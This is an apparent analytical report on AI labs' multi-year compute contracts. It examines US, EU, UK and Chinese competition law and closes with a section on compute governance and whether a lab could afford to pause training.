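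The balance could change as minimum payments use up the labs' budgets. Anthropic's supplier bills for the next twelve months already roughly equal its yearly revenue. It has cash beyond that, but a new chip maker might find a customer that likes its product and has already promised the money to others. Contracts that expire in different years make this worse, because most of the demand is never free at once. Georgiadis notes that a single seller can deliberately stagger its contracts to keep rivals out. Anthropic's end dates, spread from 2029 to 2045 across many suppliers, look more like the result of separate negotiations.

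### Smaller labs seeking chips

The evidence of harm to smaller labs is stronger. Excluding SpaceX, about 0.9 gigawatts of new short-term supply coincided with November's fall in rents, less than 2% of the estimate for 2027. If that supply caused the fall, short-term rents are very sensitive to small changes in supply, and a lab that takes a gigawatt off this market can raise costs for everyone still renting there.

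Now that Anthropic will consider sites of 50 megawatts, enough for about 17,000 GB200 GPUs, it also competes for places that a smaller lab might have rented. But Anthropic has also explored turning old coal plants and factories into data centres, according to The Indian Express, and it buys cooling equipment in advance to speed up construction. Capacity built this way might not otherwise exist, although Anthropic still competes with other labs for the chips to fill it.

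A lab that simply wants more compute could produce both effects. Bolton and Whinston's argument fits these facts better than Krattenmaker and Salop's, since Anthropic secures its own supply and leaves others with less, whether or not it means to hurt them. Evidence of idle chips, bans on subletting, or a supplier's promise to refuse a particular competitor would change that assessment.

### Neoclouds as sellers and as buyers

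Anthropic's minimum payments to the hyperscalers haven't stopped it from signing with neoclouds. Its deals with Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda are worth about $136 billion in total. The argument that long-term contracts support investment is convincing for these companies, since they need such contracts to borrow. A new neocloud also needs a customer that lenders trust, and few labs qualify.

Neoclouds may also use long contracts to keep their own customers. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) studies markets where no single buyer is large enough to decide whether a rival enters. It finds that an established seller can profitably use break-up fees to keep out a more efficient rival, however efficient that rival is. Banning the fees benefits consumers, and it also raises total welfare unless the rival is only slightly more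 efficient.

Start-ups that rent GPUs are buyers of this kind. A three-year commitment with 30% paid up front works much like a break-up fee, because a customer who leaves after a year still owes payment for the other two. To win that customer, a new cloud company with faster chips would have to wait for the contract to end or offer a deal good enough to justify paying both providers.

The model fits better here than for the frontier labs, but clouds also have an innocent reason for these terms, since lenders demand them. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) even constructs a case in which exclusive contracts lower consumer prices. The length of new contracts is a practical way to tell the explanations apart. If clouds used long terms mainly to keep customers from rivals, they would have little reason to shorten them as supply improves. The smaller clouds that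 Nvidia is helping now offer leases of one to three years, which suggests the long terms came mostly from the shortage and lenders' demands.

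## Applying competition law

By early December 2026 no competition authority had publicly challenged an AI lab's compute contract or a customer's warrant. Authorities have studied the partnerships behind the contracts and questioned how Nvidia sells its chips, and China has accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions of an old merger. In October 2025, however, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI. They claimed the deal had held down the supply of compute and raised the price of their subscriptions. Microsoft had given up the exclusivity before the suit was filed.

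The law on supply contracts mostly targets exclusivity, and none of the published compute contracts is exclusive. Before weighing a contract's benefits, an authority would ask which statute covers it, whether it stops the buyer from dealing with the supplier's rivals, and how much of the market it closes to them. Separate rules apply when one party also buys shares in the other.

### Which US law covers the contract

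Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. Section 3 of the Clayton Act (1914) forbids sellers from making a sale, lease or rebate conditional on the customer not dealing in a competitor's goods, where the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition".

Section 3 covers goods but not services, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary cloud contract such as Anthropic's with Amazon. It does apply to AMD's chip sales, and it should apply to Broadcom's equipment leases, because the statute mentions leases of machinery. Anthropic's rental of Nvidia chips from Nscale is harder to classify. A court would probably ask whether Anthropic controls the machines or just buys the computing they do.

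Section 3 of the Clayton Act covers goods but not services. This gap makes less difference because courts apply nearly the same test to services under the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares competition enforcement with the Justice Department, can also use its own statute against either kind of contract. Section 3's coverage of conditional rebates matters more. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant AMD issued to OpenAI as a sales discount for tax purposes. If its shares vested only when OpenAI avoided buying from Nvidia, a court could treat them as a conditional rebate.

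A contract can be exclusive in practice without saying so. Eaton, the dominant maker of heavy truck transmissions, gave rebates to all four North American truck makers if they bought between 70% and 97.5% of their transmissions from it, for at least five years. Its only serious competitor left the market. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Eaton, although no truck maker had promised to buy only from it. By that standard, the labs' commitments are spread widely:

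| Buyer | Supplier | Share of the buyer's stated commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 12% |
| Anthropic | Google | 14% |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | 18% |
| OpenAI | Amazon | 19% |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 34% |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 41% |

Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion and OpenAI's total $730 billion, subject to the caveats on those figures. Even if an authority treated Google and Broadcom as one supplier because both provide TPUs, they would account for about 32% of Anthropic's commitments.

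### The coal contract in Tampa Electric

The leading US case on long exclusive contracts arose from a 1955 contract in which the Tampa Electric Company agreed to buy all the coal for a new power plant in Florida from Nashville Coal for 20 years. Shortly before the first delivery, Nashville Coal said the contract broke the antitrust laws and refused to perform it. Tampa Electric had to buy coal elsewhere at a higher price, and sued.

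The lower courts agreed with the supplier. They looked at peninsular Florida, where the contract covered more coal than the whole area had been burning. In *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961) the Supreme Court reversed them and set out three steps:

1. Identify the product that the contract covers.
2. Identify the area where the seller operates and where the buyer could practicably turn for supplies.
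3. Ask whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market to competitors.

On the second step, the Court found that about 700 coal producers in the Appalachian region could have supplied the plant. They sold some 290 million tons a year, and Tampa Electric would need at most 2.25 million:

2.25 million ÷ 290 million ≈ 0.8%

The Court called this share "quite insubstantial" and upheld the contract. It saw the 20-year term as an advantage because a utility needs an assured supply of fuel. It also said that judges should consider the strength of the parties and the likely future effects, as well as the percentage.

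Later courts have usually condemned an exclusive contract only if it covers at least 30–40% of the market, and they are lenient towards contracts that a customer can leave within a year. Anthropic's planned expansion, spread over many suppliers, is about 7% of the capacity likely to arrive in 2027, and the two largest labs together might take 14–21%. A court using those figures would dismiss a claim about any single contract fairly quickly, even if the contract were exclusive.

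A plaintiff would therefore argue for a smaller market. Google and Meta largely fill their own data centres, so a new chip designer that needs one large outside customer might have only OpenAI and Anthropic to approach. These two account for 47% and 43% of the signed contracts in AIStockWire's ledger, so a truly exclusive contract with either would cross the usual threshold. I think a court would be reluctant to accept such a narrow market, because Meta buys from AMD, and Microsoft and Oracle also run AMD's new racks. But the choice of market could decide the case, as it did in Tampa.

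### When the seller has a monopoly

Exclusive contracts face a stricter rule when the seller has a monopoly. In 2001 an appeals court ruled in the Microsoft case that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can break section 2 of the Sherman Act even if they cover less than the 40–50% of the market that it said section 1 usually requires. In the Justice Department's section 2 case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had unlawfully kept its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those contracts covered about half of US searches. Because monopolists face this stricter rule, *Semiconductor Antitrust* (2026), a Legal 500 guide for company lawyers, advises chip companies to take extra care over exclusivity, tying and unequal access.

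Whether Nvidia is legally a monopoly depends on how an authority measures its sales. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1945 that 90% of a market was enough, that 60 or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Published figures for Nvidia's share are 81%, 65%, 49% and, as a forecast for 2027, 33%, so each side in a trial could cite an estimate that supports its case.

AMD is much too small to violate section 2 of the Sherman Act. Its warrants could push the effective price of its chips below zero on some assumptions, but a low price breaks US law only if it is below cost and the seller is likely to recover the loss later through higher prices. With at most 7–10% of the market, AMD has little prospect of recovering the loss.

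### A smaller lab that can't get chips

There is stronger evidence of harm to smaller buyers than to chip makers, but US law protects these buyers less. A company can generally choose its customers, and the Supreme Court has kept the exceptions very narrow. If a cloud company rents all its capacity to Anthropic because Anthropic pays more, a start-up that loses out has no claim. It might have one if Anthropic paid the cloud company to turn the start-up away.

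A claim that a large lab deliberately bought too much compute would have to meet the test in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), in which a sawmill accused a larger one of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the higher bids made the larger firm lose money on what it sold, and that it was likely to recover the loss later by paying less for logs. A plaintiff could try to prove the first part against OpenAI, whose revenue covered only about 38% of its costs in 2025, although much of that spending was on research. The second part looks hopeless because OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a buyer of that size can't force down chip prices when suppliers have other customers waiting.

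The Robinson-Patman Act (1936) addresses a small buyer's likely complaint more directly. It bars a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition. A lab that pays AMD's full price while OpenAI gets shares could invoke it, but AMD could argue that it was matching a competitor's offer. Like section 3, the act covers only goods. The FTC's case against a drinks distributor in December 2024 was its first under the act in more than twenty years.

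### Buying part of a customer or a supplier

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying "any part" of a company's shares or assets where the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, so buying a small stake can break the law. The section exempts shares that the buyer holds only as an investment.

The closest precedent for the compute deals involves a supplier that owned part of its customer. The chemical company du Pont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. In 1946 it supplied 67% of General Motors's paints and finishes and 52% of its fabrics. The government sued in 1949, some thirty years after the purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the purchase broke section 7 of the Clayton Act because du Pont had probably won this business through its shares and not only through the quality of its products. A supplier that buys a stake in an AI lab today could therefore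 face a challenge decades later, even if nobody objects at the time of the purchase.

The AI suppliers hold smaller stakes than du Pont held in General Motors, and they have smaller shares of the labs' business. Nvidia paid $30 billion for roughly 3.5% of OpenAI, at a valuation of about $850 billion, and OpenAI also buys chips from AMD and Cerebras. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, and Amazon has 12% of Anthropic's stated commitments, whereas du Pont supplied 67% of General Motors' paint. The cases would look more alike if a lab began dropping its other suppliers soon after taking money from Nvidia or Amazon.

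The 2023 merger guidelines describe three ways a partial stake in a company can harm competition. The owner can influence the company's decisions, have less incentive to compete with it because it shares the profits, or learn its confidential information. AMD's warrants raise the third concern in an unusual way, because the information could be about another customer. OpenAI and Meta are rivals, each could own about 8% of AMD, and AMD knows what both have ordered.

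Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The Legal 500 describes a recent FTC case over the gunmaker Beretta's plan to appoint directors at its competitor Ruger. Under the proposed settlement, Beretta can nominate only people who are independent of it. Section 8 would also apply if Google, which trains its own models, wanted one of its executives on Anthropic's board.

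### When a warrant has to be notified

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the buyer of a large block of voting shares must notify the FTC and the Justice Department first and then usually wait 30 days. In 2026 the basic threshold is $133.9 million. The rules under the Act treat a warrant in steps:

1. A security that will carry votes only after conversion or exercise is a "convertible voting security". The FTC treats warrants this way.
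2. Section 802.31 of the rules exempts the purchase of such securities, so OpenAI and Meta had no duty to notify when AMD issued their warrants.
3. Section 801.32 makes the conversion an acquisition. The customer has to notify before it turns the warrant into shares.
4. For listed shares, section 801.10 uses the market price or the price paid, whichever is higher. Paying one cent a share doesn't keep a customer below the threshold.
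5. Section 802.9 exempts holdings of up to 10% that the buyer acquires "solely for the purpose of investment".

At $540 a share, OpenAI would reach the threshold with about 248,000 AMD shares, or 0.16% of its full warrant, and any realistic tranche is far larger. OpenAI could try to use the investment exemption, since even the whole warrant would give it less than 10% of AMD. But the FTC has long regarded competing with a company as inconsistent with holding its shares purely as an investment, and both OpenAI and Meta are developing their own accelerators. Whether that makes them AMD's competitors is arguable, because neither is known to sell its accelerators.

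An authority may therefore get its first formal notice of the equity in 2029 or 2030, after the warrant has influenced purchases for years. Some stakes may never require notification. Shares without a vote for directors don't count as voting securities, so a supplier that converts Anthropic's notes into non-voting shares doesn't have to notify the authority. The chip orders don't require notification either, because the rules exempt purchases of new goods in the ordinary course of business. Section 7 still applies to purchases that don't require notification, but the authority has to find out about them some other way.

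Nvidia's deal with Groq, an inference-chip start-up, also fell outside the usual merger review. The companies called it a "nonexclusive licensing agreement", and in general only an exclusive licence counts as buying an asset. According to The Indian Express, the Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the deal was announced in December 2025 and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The newspaper's sources said the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't undo the deal.

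A fine for failing to notify would be small for Nvidia. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion Reuters reported for the deal. The largest US penalty so far for taking control of a company before the waiting period ended was $5.68 million, according to Mondaq's *The Toll Of Non-compliance*.

Undoing such a deal would require the bolder argument that it harmed competition. In a *Yale Law Journal* analysis cited by the National Law Review, David Wong argues that section 7 should cover deals that transfer a start-up's people and know-how, even if the start-up stays legally independent. If courts accepted this, they might apply the same reasoning to a compute contract that came with enough technical and commercial control, though such a contract is very different from hiring a company's chief executive.

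### The European rules on long contracts

EU competition law covers both goods and services. Article 101 of the EU treaty deals with agreements, and Article 102 deals with abuse by a dominant company.

Under Article 101, a regulation from 2022 exempts most supply agreements if the supplier and the buyer each have a market share of no more than 30%. It doesn't exempt a "non-compete" obligation that lasts more than five years, which includes a duty to buy more than 80% of one's needs from one supplier. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon run for seven and ten years, but neither comes near 80% of its purchases, so the five-year limit doesn't apply. Nvidia's market share is too high for the exemption, so an authority would have to judge its agreements individually.

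Under EU law, courts can also assess the combined effect of many contracts. In *Delimitis* (1991), a case about a German pub that had to buy its brewery's beer, the Court of Justice asked whether all the similar contracts in the market made it hard for a new brewery to enter. If they did, a contract was unlawful only if it contributed significantly to that effect. A neocloud with three-year leases could use this as a defence, since its leases are a tiny part of the market.

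Article 102 applies to dominant companies, and EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50% or more. Nvidia's share is above that level on most estimates. The leading case on a similar market is against Intel, which the European Commission fined €1.06 billion in 2009, mostly for rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. These rebates threatened Intel's rival AMD.

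EU courts had long presumed that such rebates were illegal. In 2017 the Court of Justice kept the presumption but held that if the company produces evidence that its rebates couldn't shut out competitors, the Commission has to examine how much of the market they covered, how long they lasted, how large they were and whether there was a plan to exclude equally efficient rivals. In 2022 the General Court found errors in the Commission's analysis and annulled its finding on rebates, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2024. The General Court upheld a separate finding that Intel had paid computer makers to delay or cancel particular products with AMD chips. The Commission fined Intel €376 million for this in 2023, and a court later cut the fine to about €237 million.

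The test for an equally efficient rival can be worked out for an imaginary Nvidia rebate. Suppose the list price is $10, a chip costs $2.50 to make, and a customer gets 20% off everything if it buys only from Nvidia. Software ties some of its work to Nvidia whatever happens, so a rival can compete only for the rest, the contestable share. If the customer moves that share to the rival, it loses its rebate on all the other chips, and the rival has to make up for it:

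Highest price the rival can charge = list price × (1 − rebate ÷ contestable share)

| Contestable share of the customer's needs | Rival's highest price | Could a rival with Nvidia's costs match it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $6.00 | yes |
| 30% | $3.33 | yes |
| 25% | $2.00 | no, it loses $0.50 a chip |

The rebate shuts out an equally efficient rival when the contestable share falls below about 27%. Nvidia's high margin helps its defence, because a rival with the same costs has a lot of room to cut its price. The Commission would also have to prove the size of the contestable share, and labs like Anthropic, which can move work between four kinds of chip, would be weak evidence that the share is that small.

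### What the Justice Department is asking Nvidia

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is the one most likely to cover supply terms. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that in 2024 officials worried that Nvidia made it hard to switch to other suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia acknowledged that it allocated chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest.

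The US Department of Justice has recently asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it has pressured customers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered bigger allocations of AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Lawyers call this tying, which means using customers' need for one product to sell them another. During a shortage, tying can work without a discount or written condition, because a customer that expects to wait a year for GPUs has a strong reason to add switches to the order. The lack of explicit terms also makes tying hard to prove.

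The department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, would let it control a basic distribution point for AI. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies, and it expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The department can block the purchase most easily before it closes, but its wider investigation has no such deadline.

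In November the news site Semafor reported a Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia, hours after Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive over a separate scandal. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* links the two events, but Semafor didn't say what the investigation covers. It may well be the one Reuters described weeks earlier, so Semafor's report is not good evidence of a new case.

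### The FTC's report on partnerships

The FTC has looked most directly at deals that combine investment with compute. In January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on documents the agency had ordered the five companies to produce. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for a share of revenue or profit, consultation rights and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud.

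FTC staff were concerned that partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it costly for the labs to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days after the report, partly dissented. The report predates nearly all of the gigawatt contracts.

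The agency has since focused on other issues. Ferguson said in January 2026 that it was examining whether companies structure licence-and-hire deals to avoid review. It is also reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs to most chip makers, is using its control of those designs to favour its own data-centre chips (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

### Britain's cloud inquiry

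The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It did so for cloud services, and its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was "not working well". Amazon and Microsoft each have about 40% of the UK market, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*, and fewer than 1% of customers switch providers.

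The CMA's cloud inquiry examined committed spend agreements, the ordinary customer's version of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. The CMA defines these as agreements in which a customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a percentage discount (quoted in Kaur, *CMA inquiry group publishes provisional findings of cloud services market investigation*). The law firm Mills & Reeve lists them among the things that lock customers in. But the provisional decision of January 2025 did not find that they were harming competition, and the inquiry's proposals targeted fees for moving data out, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licences. The inquiry appears to have left minimum-spend contracts largely unchanged.

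The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary changes to data fees and compatibility (Kirkwood, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, 2026). In October it said the two companies could do more, and in November it made a further request for evidence (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a deadline of 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

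The CMA has also reviewed three investors' partnerships with AI labs under merger law: Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. It closed these inquiries in 2024 and 2025 because none of the partnerships qualified as a merger it could investigate, so it didn't decide whether they were good for competition. No authority has come closer to a formal ruling on deals that combine shares with compute.

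### Brussels, Paris and Beijing

In 2024 the European Commission decided that Microsoft hadn't taken control of OpenAI, but it asked for more information about the exclusivity clauses in their compute contract. Microsoft later retreated from exclusivity, which removed most of the reason to pursue the question. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms, and aimed to finish within about a year.

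EU merger rules cover only deals that give control of a company and, normally, only those in which at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A warrant for 8% of AMD does not give control, and Hugging Face, with about $150 million of revenue, is below the turnover threshold. Ten civil society groups have still asked European authorities to investigate the purchase of Hugging Face. According to Bologa, an EU court was due to rule in December 2026 on whether the Commission could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of the software company Run:ai, which was also below the threshold. If Nvidia wins, it will be harder for the Commission to review deals of this size.

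French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In June 2024 the French competition authority published an opinion on generative AI that described price fixing, limits on production and unfair contract terms as potential risks that market participants had raised. Kirkwood summarises the opinion as finding that Nvidia was probably abusing its position, which is a stronger claim than the opinion made. In December 2025 Kirkwood judged that most of the inquiries into Nvidia had stalled.

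China has gone furthest in applying competition law. It approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public ones required Nvidia to supply Chinese customers without discrimination and to keep its products compatible with competitors', according to the Romanian outlet Antena 3, citing Reuters. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and the country's anti-monopoly law, without saying how. Nvidia has replied that US export rules forced it to sell weaker products in China. The regulator hasn't published a final decision.

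China could fine Nvidia 1–10% of its previous year's revenue, which The Tech Portal's *China’s regulator finds Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law after preliminary probe* (2025) says could reach several billion dollars. Ten percent of the $17 billion in Chinese sales that it cites would be $1.7 billion, so a larger fine would have to be based on more than Chinese sales. The case is weaker as a precedent for other countries because the regulator announced its finding during trade talks between the US and China, and based it on a promise that Nvidia made in 2020 and hasn't made to any Western authority.

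### Why it is harder to attack a buyer with several suppliers

If Microsoft were still OpenAI's only cloud provider, a competition authority would have a simple case. One contract would close off a very large customer to rival suppliers, and the authority could ask a court to strike out one clause. But OpenAI now has contracts with five large cloud and chip suppliers, and less firm agreements with others. Each of the five can show that it won its share of the business against the others, and OpenAI is free to buy elsewhere.

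A competition authority could assess the contracts' combined effect. The US Supreme Court allowed something similar in 1949, when it condemned an oil company's exclusive contracts with petrol stations. Those contracts covered only 6.7% of sales in the western US, but the court ruled against them partly because the other big oil companies had similar ones, and together they covered about 65%. Buyers or owners have probably reserved 80–90% of the accelerators arriving in 2027. But each petrol station had agreed to sell only one brand, whereas a buyer with a fixed order for a million TPUs can still order a million GPUs. Courts also generally don't treat a large order as exclusive dealing just because it uses up the seller's stock.

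There is also no evidence that the suppliers or the labs agreed among themselves to divide up capacity. Without an agreement, each company is responsible only for its own contracts, and parallel decisions by companies facing the same shortage are legal. The Legal 500 describes a class action in which buyers of ordinary memory chips face this difficulty. They claim that makers with over 90% of DRAM revenue coordinated a shift to high-bandwidth memory and raised prices by 700% over four years. The makers dispute this, and the memory shortage gave each of them a reason to do the same thing alone. An agreement among the labs would be much easier to challenge, which is why AI companies have sought an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

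An authority would also have to rebut the buyer's own reason for using several suppliers. Anthropic uses several to protect itself against suppliers that compete with it, and its orders helped Google's and Amazon's chips take market share from Nvidia. A judge applying Tampa Electric would count both the protection and the added competition in the contracts' favour.

Outsiders can't see most of the terms that could change this. These terms include a ban on subletting, a right to match any competitor's offer, a promise to supply one lab ahead of another, and a rebate that depends on the customer's share of purchases. The Legal 500 also names preferred access to chips, long supply commitments and investments as features that may draw a review. A competition authority can demand the unredacted contracts from AMD, Nvidia and the labs, and it needs much less evidence to do so than to sue.

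## What pre-committed compute does to AI oversight

A competition authority would read compute contracts for signs that someone is shutting out rivals. A regulator worried about dangerous AI systems would read them to see who controls the chips, because whoever does can watch, limit or stop the training of a powerful model. Researchers use the term compute governance for overseeing AI through control of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. Several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the group disagreed about which of the policies in the paper were desirable.

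### Why chips are easier to control than software

AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments find these hard to police. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict one, the RSA encryption method, and failed. Chips are easier to control because a chip can't do two customers' work at once, and its owner can disconnect a user. Large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of power. The most advanced chips also depend on a few companies, above all TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

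Chips are easy to count as well, so an outsider can estimate how large a model a company could train:

Operations in a training run = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed × seconds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days (10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds), while 1,000 would take about eight years. A regulator who knows who owns the chips can therefore ignore most companies.

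Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government could do with this information. It could see who is building powerful systems, for example through a registry of chips. It could steer compute towards useful projects, or slow AI progress as a whole. It could enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

The same authors describe the method's limits. A satellite image can show a data centre but not which models run in it, so the owner would have to report on its customers, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without coming near a compute threshold.

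Long contracts make compute easier to count because they reveal capacity years before it exists. A regulator can learn from Anthropic's prospectus roughly how much compute the company will have in 2027, and that it has reserved Google chips for 2028 to 2031. But OpenAI has published no prospectus, and Google and Meta don't need contracts for the chips they own.

### Checking who rents the chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that cloud companies do some of the monitoring. The draft rule would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

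The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, still described it as a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the order behind the identity checks in January 2021. The reports on training came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

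Even if finalized, the rule would have missed the largest contracts because it covered only foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Anthropic Direct also has no cloud company as an intermediary, and none of the landlords and lenders involved is well placed to know what Anthropic trains. Sastry and colleagues' version would work better here because AI developers would report as well as cloud companies.

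### Few suppliers, with a stake in the labs

Concentration makes monitoring easier. Five US hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, so their reports could cover most of it. Tracking the same chips across a thousand small owners would take far more inspectors, and some owners would be outside US jurisdiction.

The government would then rely on companies that profit from the labs they watch. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% in July 2026, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter. If Amazon reported that Anthropic had broken a safety rule, it would reduce the value of its own investment. Amazon also builds competing models, which gives it a reason to exaggerate a rival's violations. A regulator could deal with both problems by sending its own inspectors and using the cloud companies'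 reports as a supplement.

Financing creates a further conflict because Broadcom and Blackstone could lose billions if Anthropic stopped paying for its racks. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A government that wanted to shut down a lab would also have to consider the lab's lenders, who would presumably lobby against the shutdown.

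Buying from several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to stop a lab. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and could have halted its training. Amazon accounts for only 12% of Anthropic's stated commitments. Losing it would hurt Anthropic badly, but the lab could move its most important work to other suppliers' chips. The contracts also limit when suppliers can withdraw. Broadcom, for example, couldn't end its lease just because it thought a training run was reckless. Other contracts may let a supplier suspend a customer for unsafe use, but this isn't clear from the public versions.

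The US government could order all the suppliers to act together, since nearly all of them are American. Pressure on TSMC would take effect more slowly, because TSMC can stop making new chips but has no control over those already running. If deliveries stopped on 1 January 2027, Anthropic would end the year with about 3.5 gigawatts of compute, half of what it had planned but still enough to train a very large model.

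Spreading orders across suppliers also protects a lab from a supplier that wants to cut it off for commercial reasons. Anthropic told investors that a supplier could curtail, reprice or end its access to compute, and three of its suppliers sell rival models. Whether spreading orders is good for oversight depends on who would otherwise be able to cut off a lab's compute, and today that would mostly be its competitors.

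### Whether a lab can still afford to stop

A lab that owes its suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year might be unable to stop training even if it wanted to. Downing estimates that Anthropic's five largest stated deals cost about $103 billion a year. Spreading the October contract amounts over their terms gives the same total.

| Supplier | Basis | Cost per year | If Anthropic pauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
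| SpaceX | $3.1bn a month | $37bn | can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn over 5 years | $32bn | still owed |
| Google | $114.5bn over 7¼ years | $16bn | still owed |
| Amazon | $110bn over 10 years | $11bn | still owed |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn over 6½ years | $7bn | still owed |
| Total | | $103bn | $66bn still owed |

The $103 billion is a yearly rate that applies only once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's bill from all suppliers for the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit lines at the end of September, and has since raised roughly $80 billion more by selling shares. Whether Anthropic could afford a pause depends mainly on which activities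 it stops.

If Anthropic stopped training new models for a few months and kept selling the old ones, its revenue would continue at about $68 billion a year, and it could earn more by using some of the idle chips to serve customers. Serving customers took less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so moving half of the research chips to that work would at least double its capacity. Downing reports that customers want more than Anthropic can supply, though nobody outside the company knows how much more they would buy. Anthropic could also use the chips for safety research, which is one purpose of a pause.

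Take-or-pay terms remove one advantage of pausing training. A lab that paid by the hour would save the cost of the training it skipped, but Anthropic would owe its suppliers the same amount. If research still uses two thirds of Anthropic's compute, it accounts for about $47 billion of this year's bill. Managers who see that much compute used for less important work will want to resume training, even though the pause adds nothing to the bill.

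Stopping sales as well would be much more expensive. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, compute costs of $5.6 billion and an operating profit of close to $1 billion, which leaves other costs of about $5 billion, or $20 billion a year. About $447.5 billion of commitments falls due by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves about $116 billion for each year after that. With no revenue at all, the outlook is roughly this:

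- first year: $70.7 billion + $20 billion ≈ $91 billion
- each later year: $116 billion + $20 billion = $136 billion
- money available in September lasts about 17 months, and about two years with the share sale

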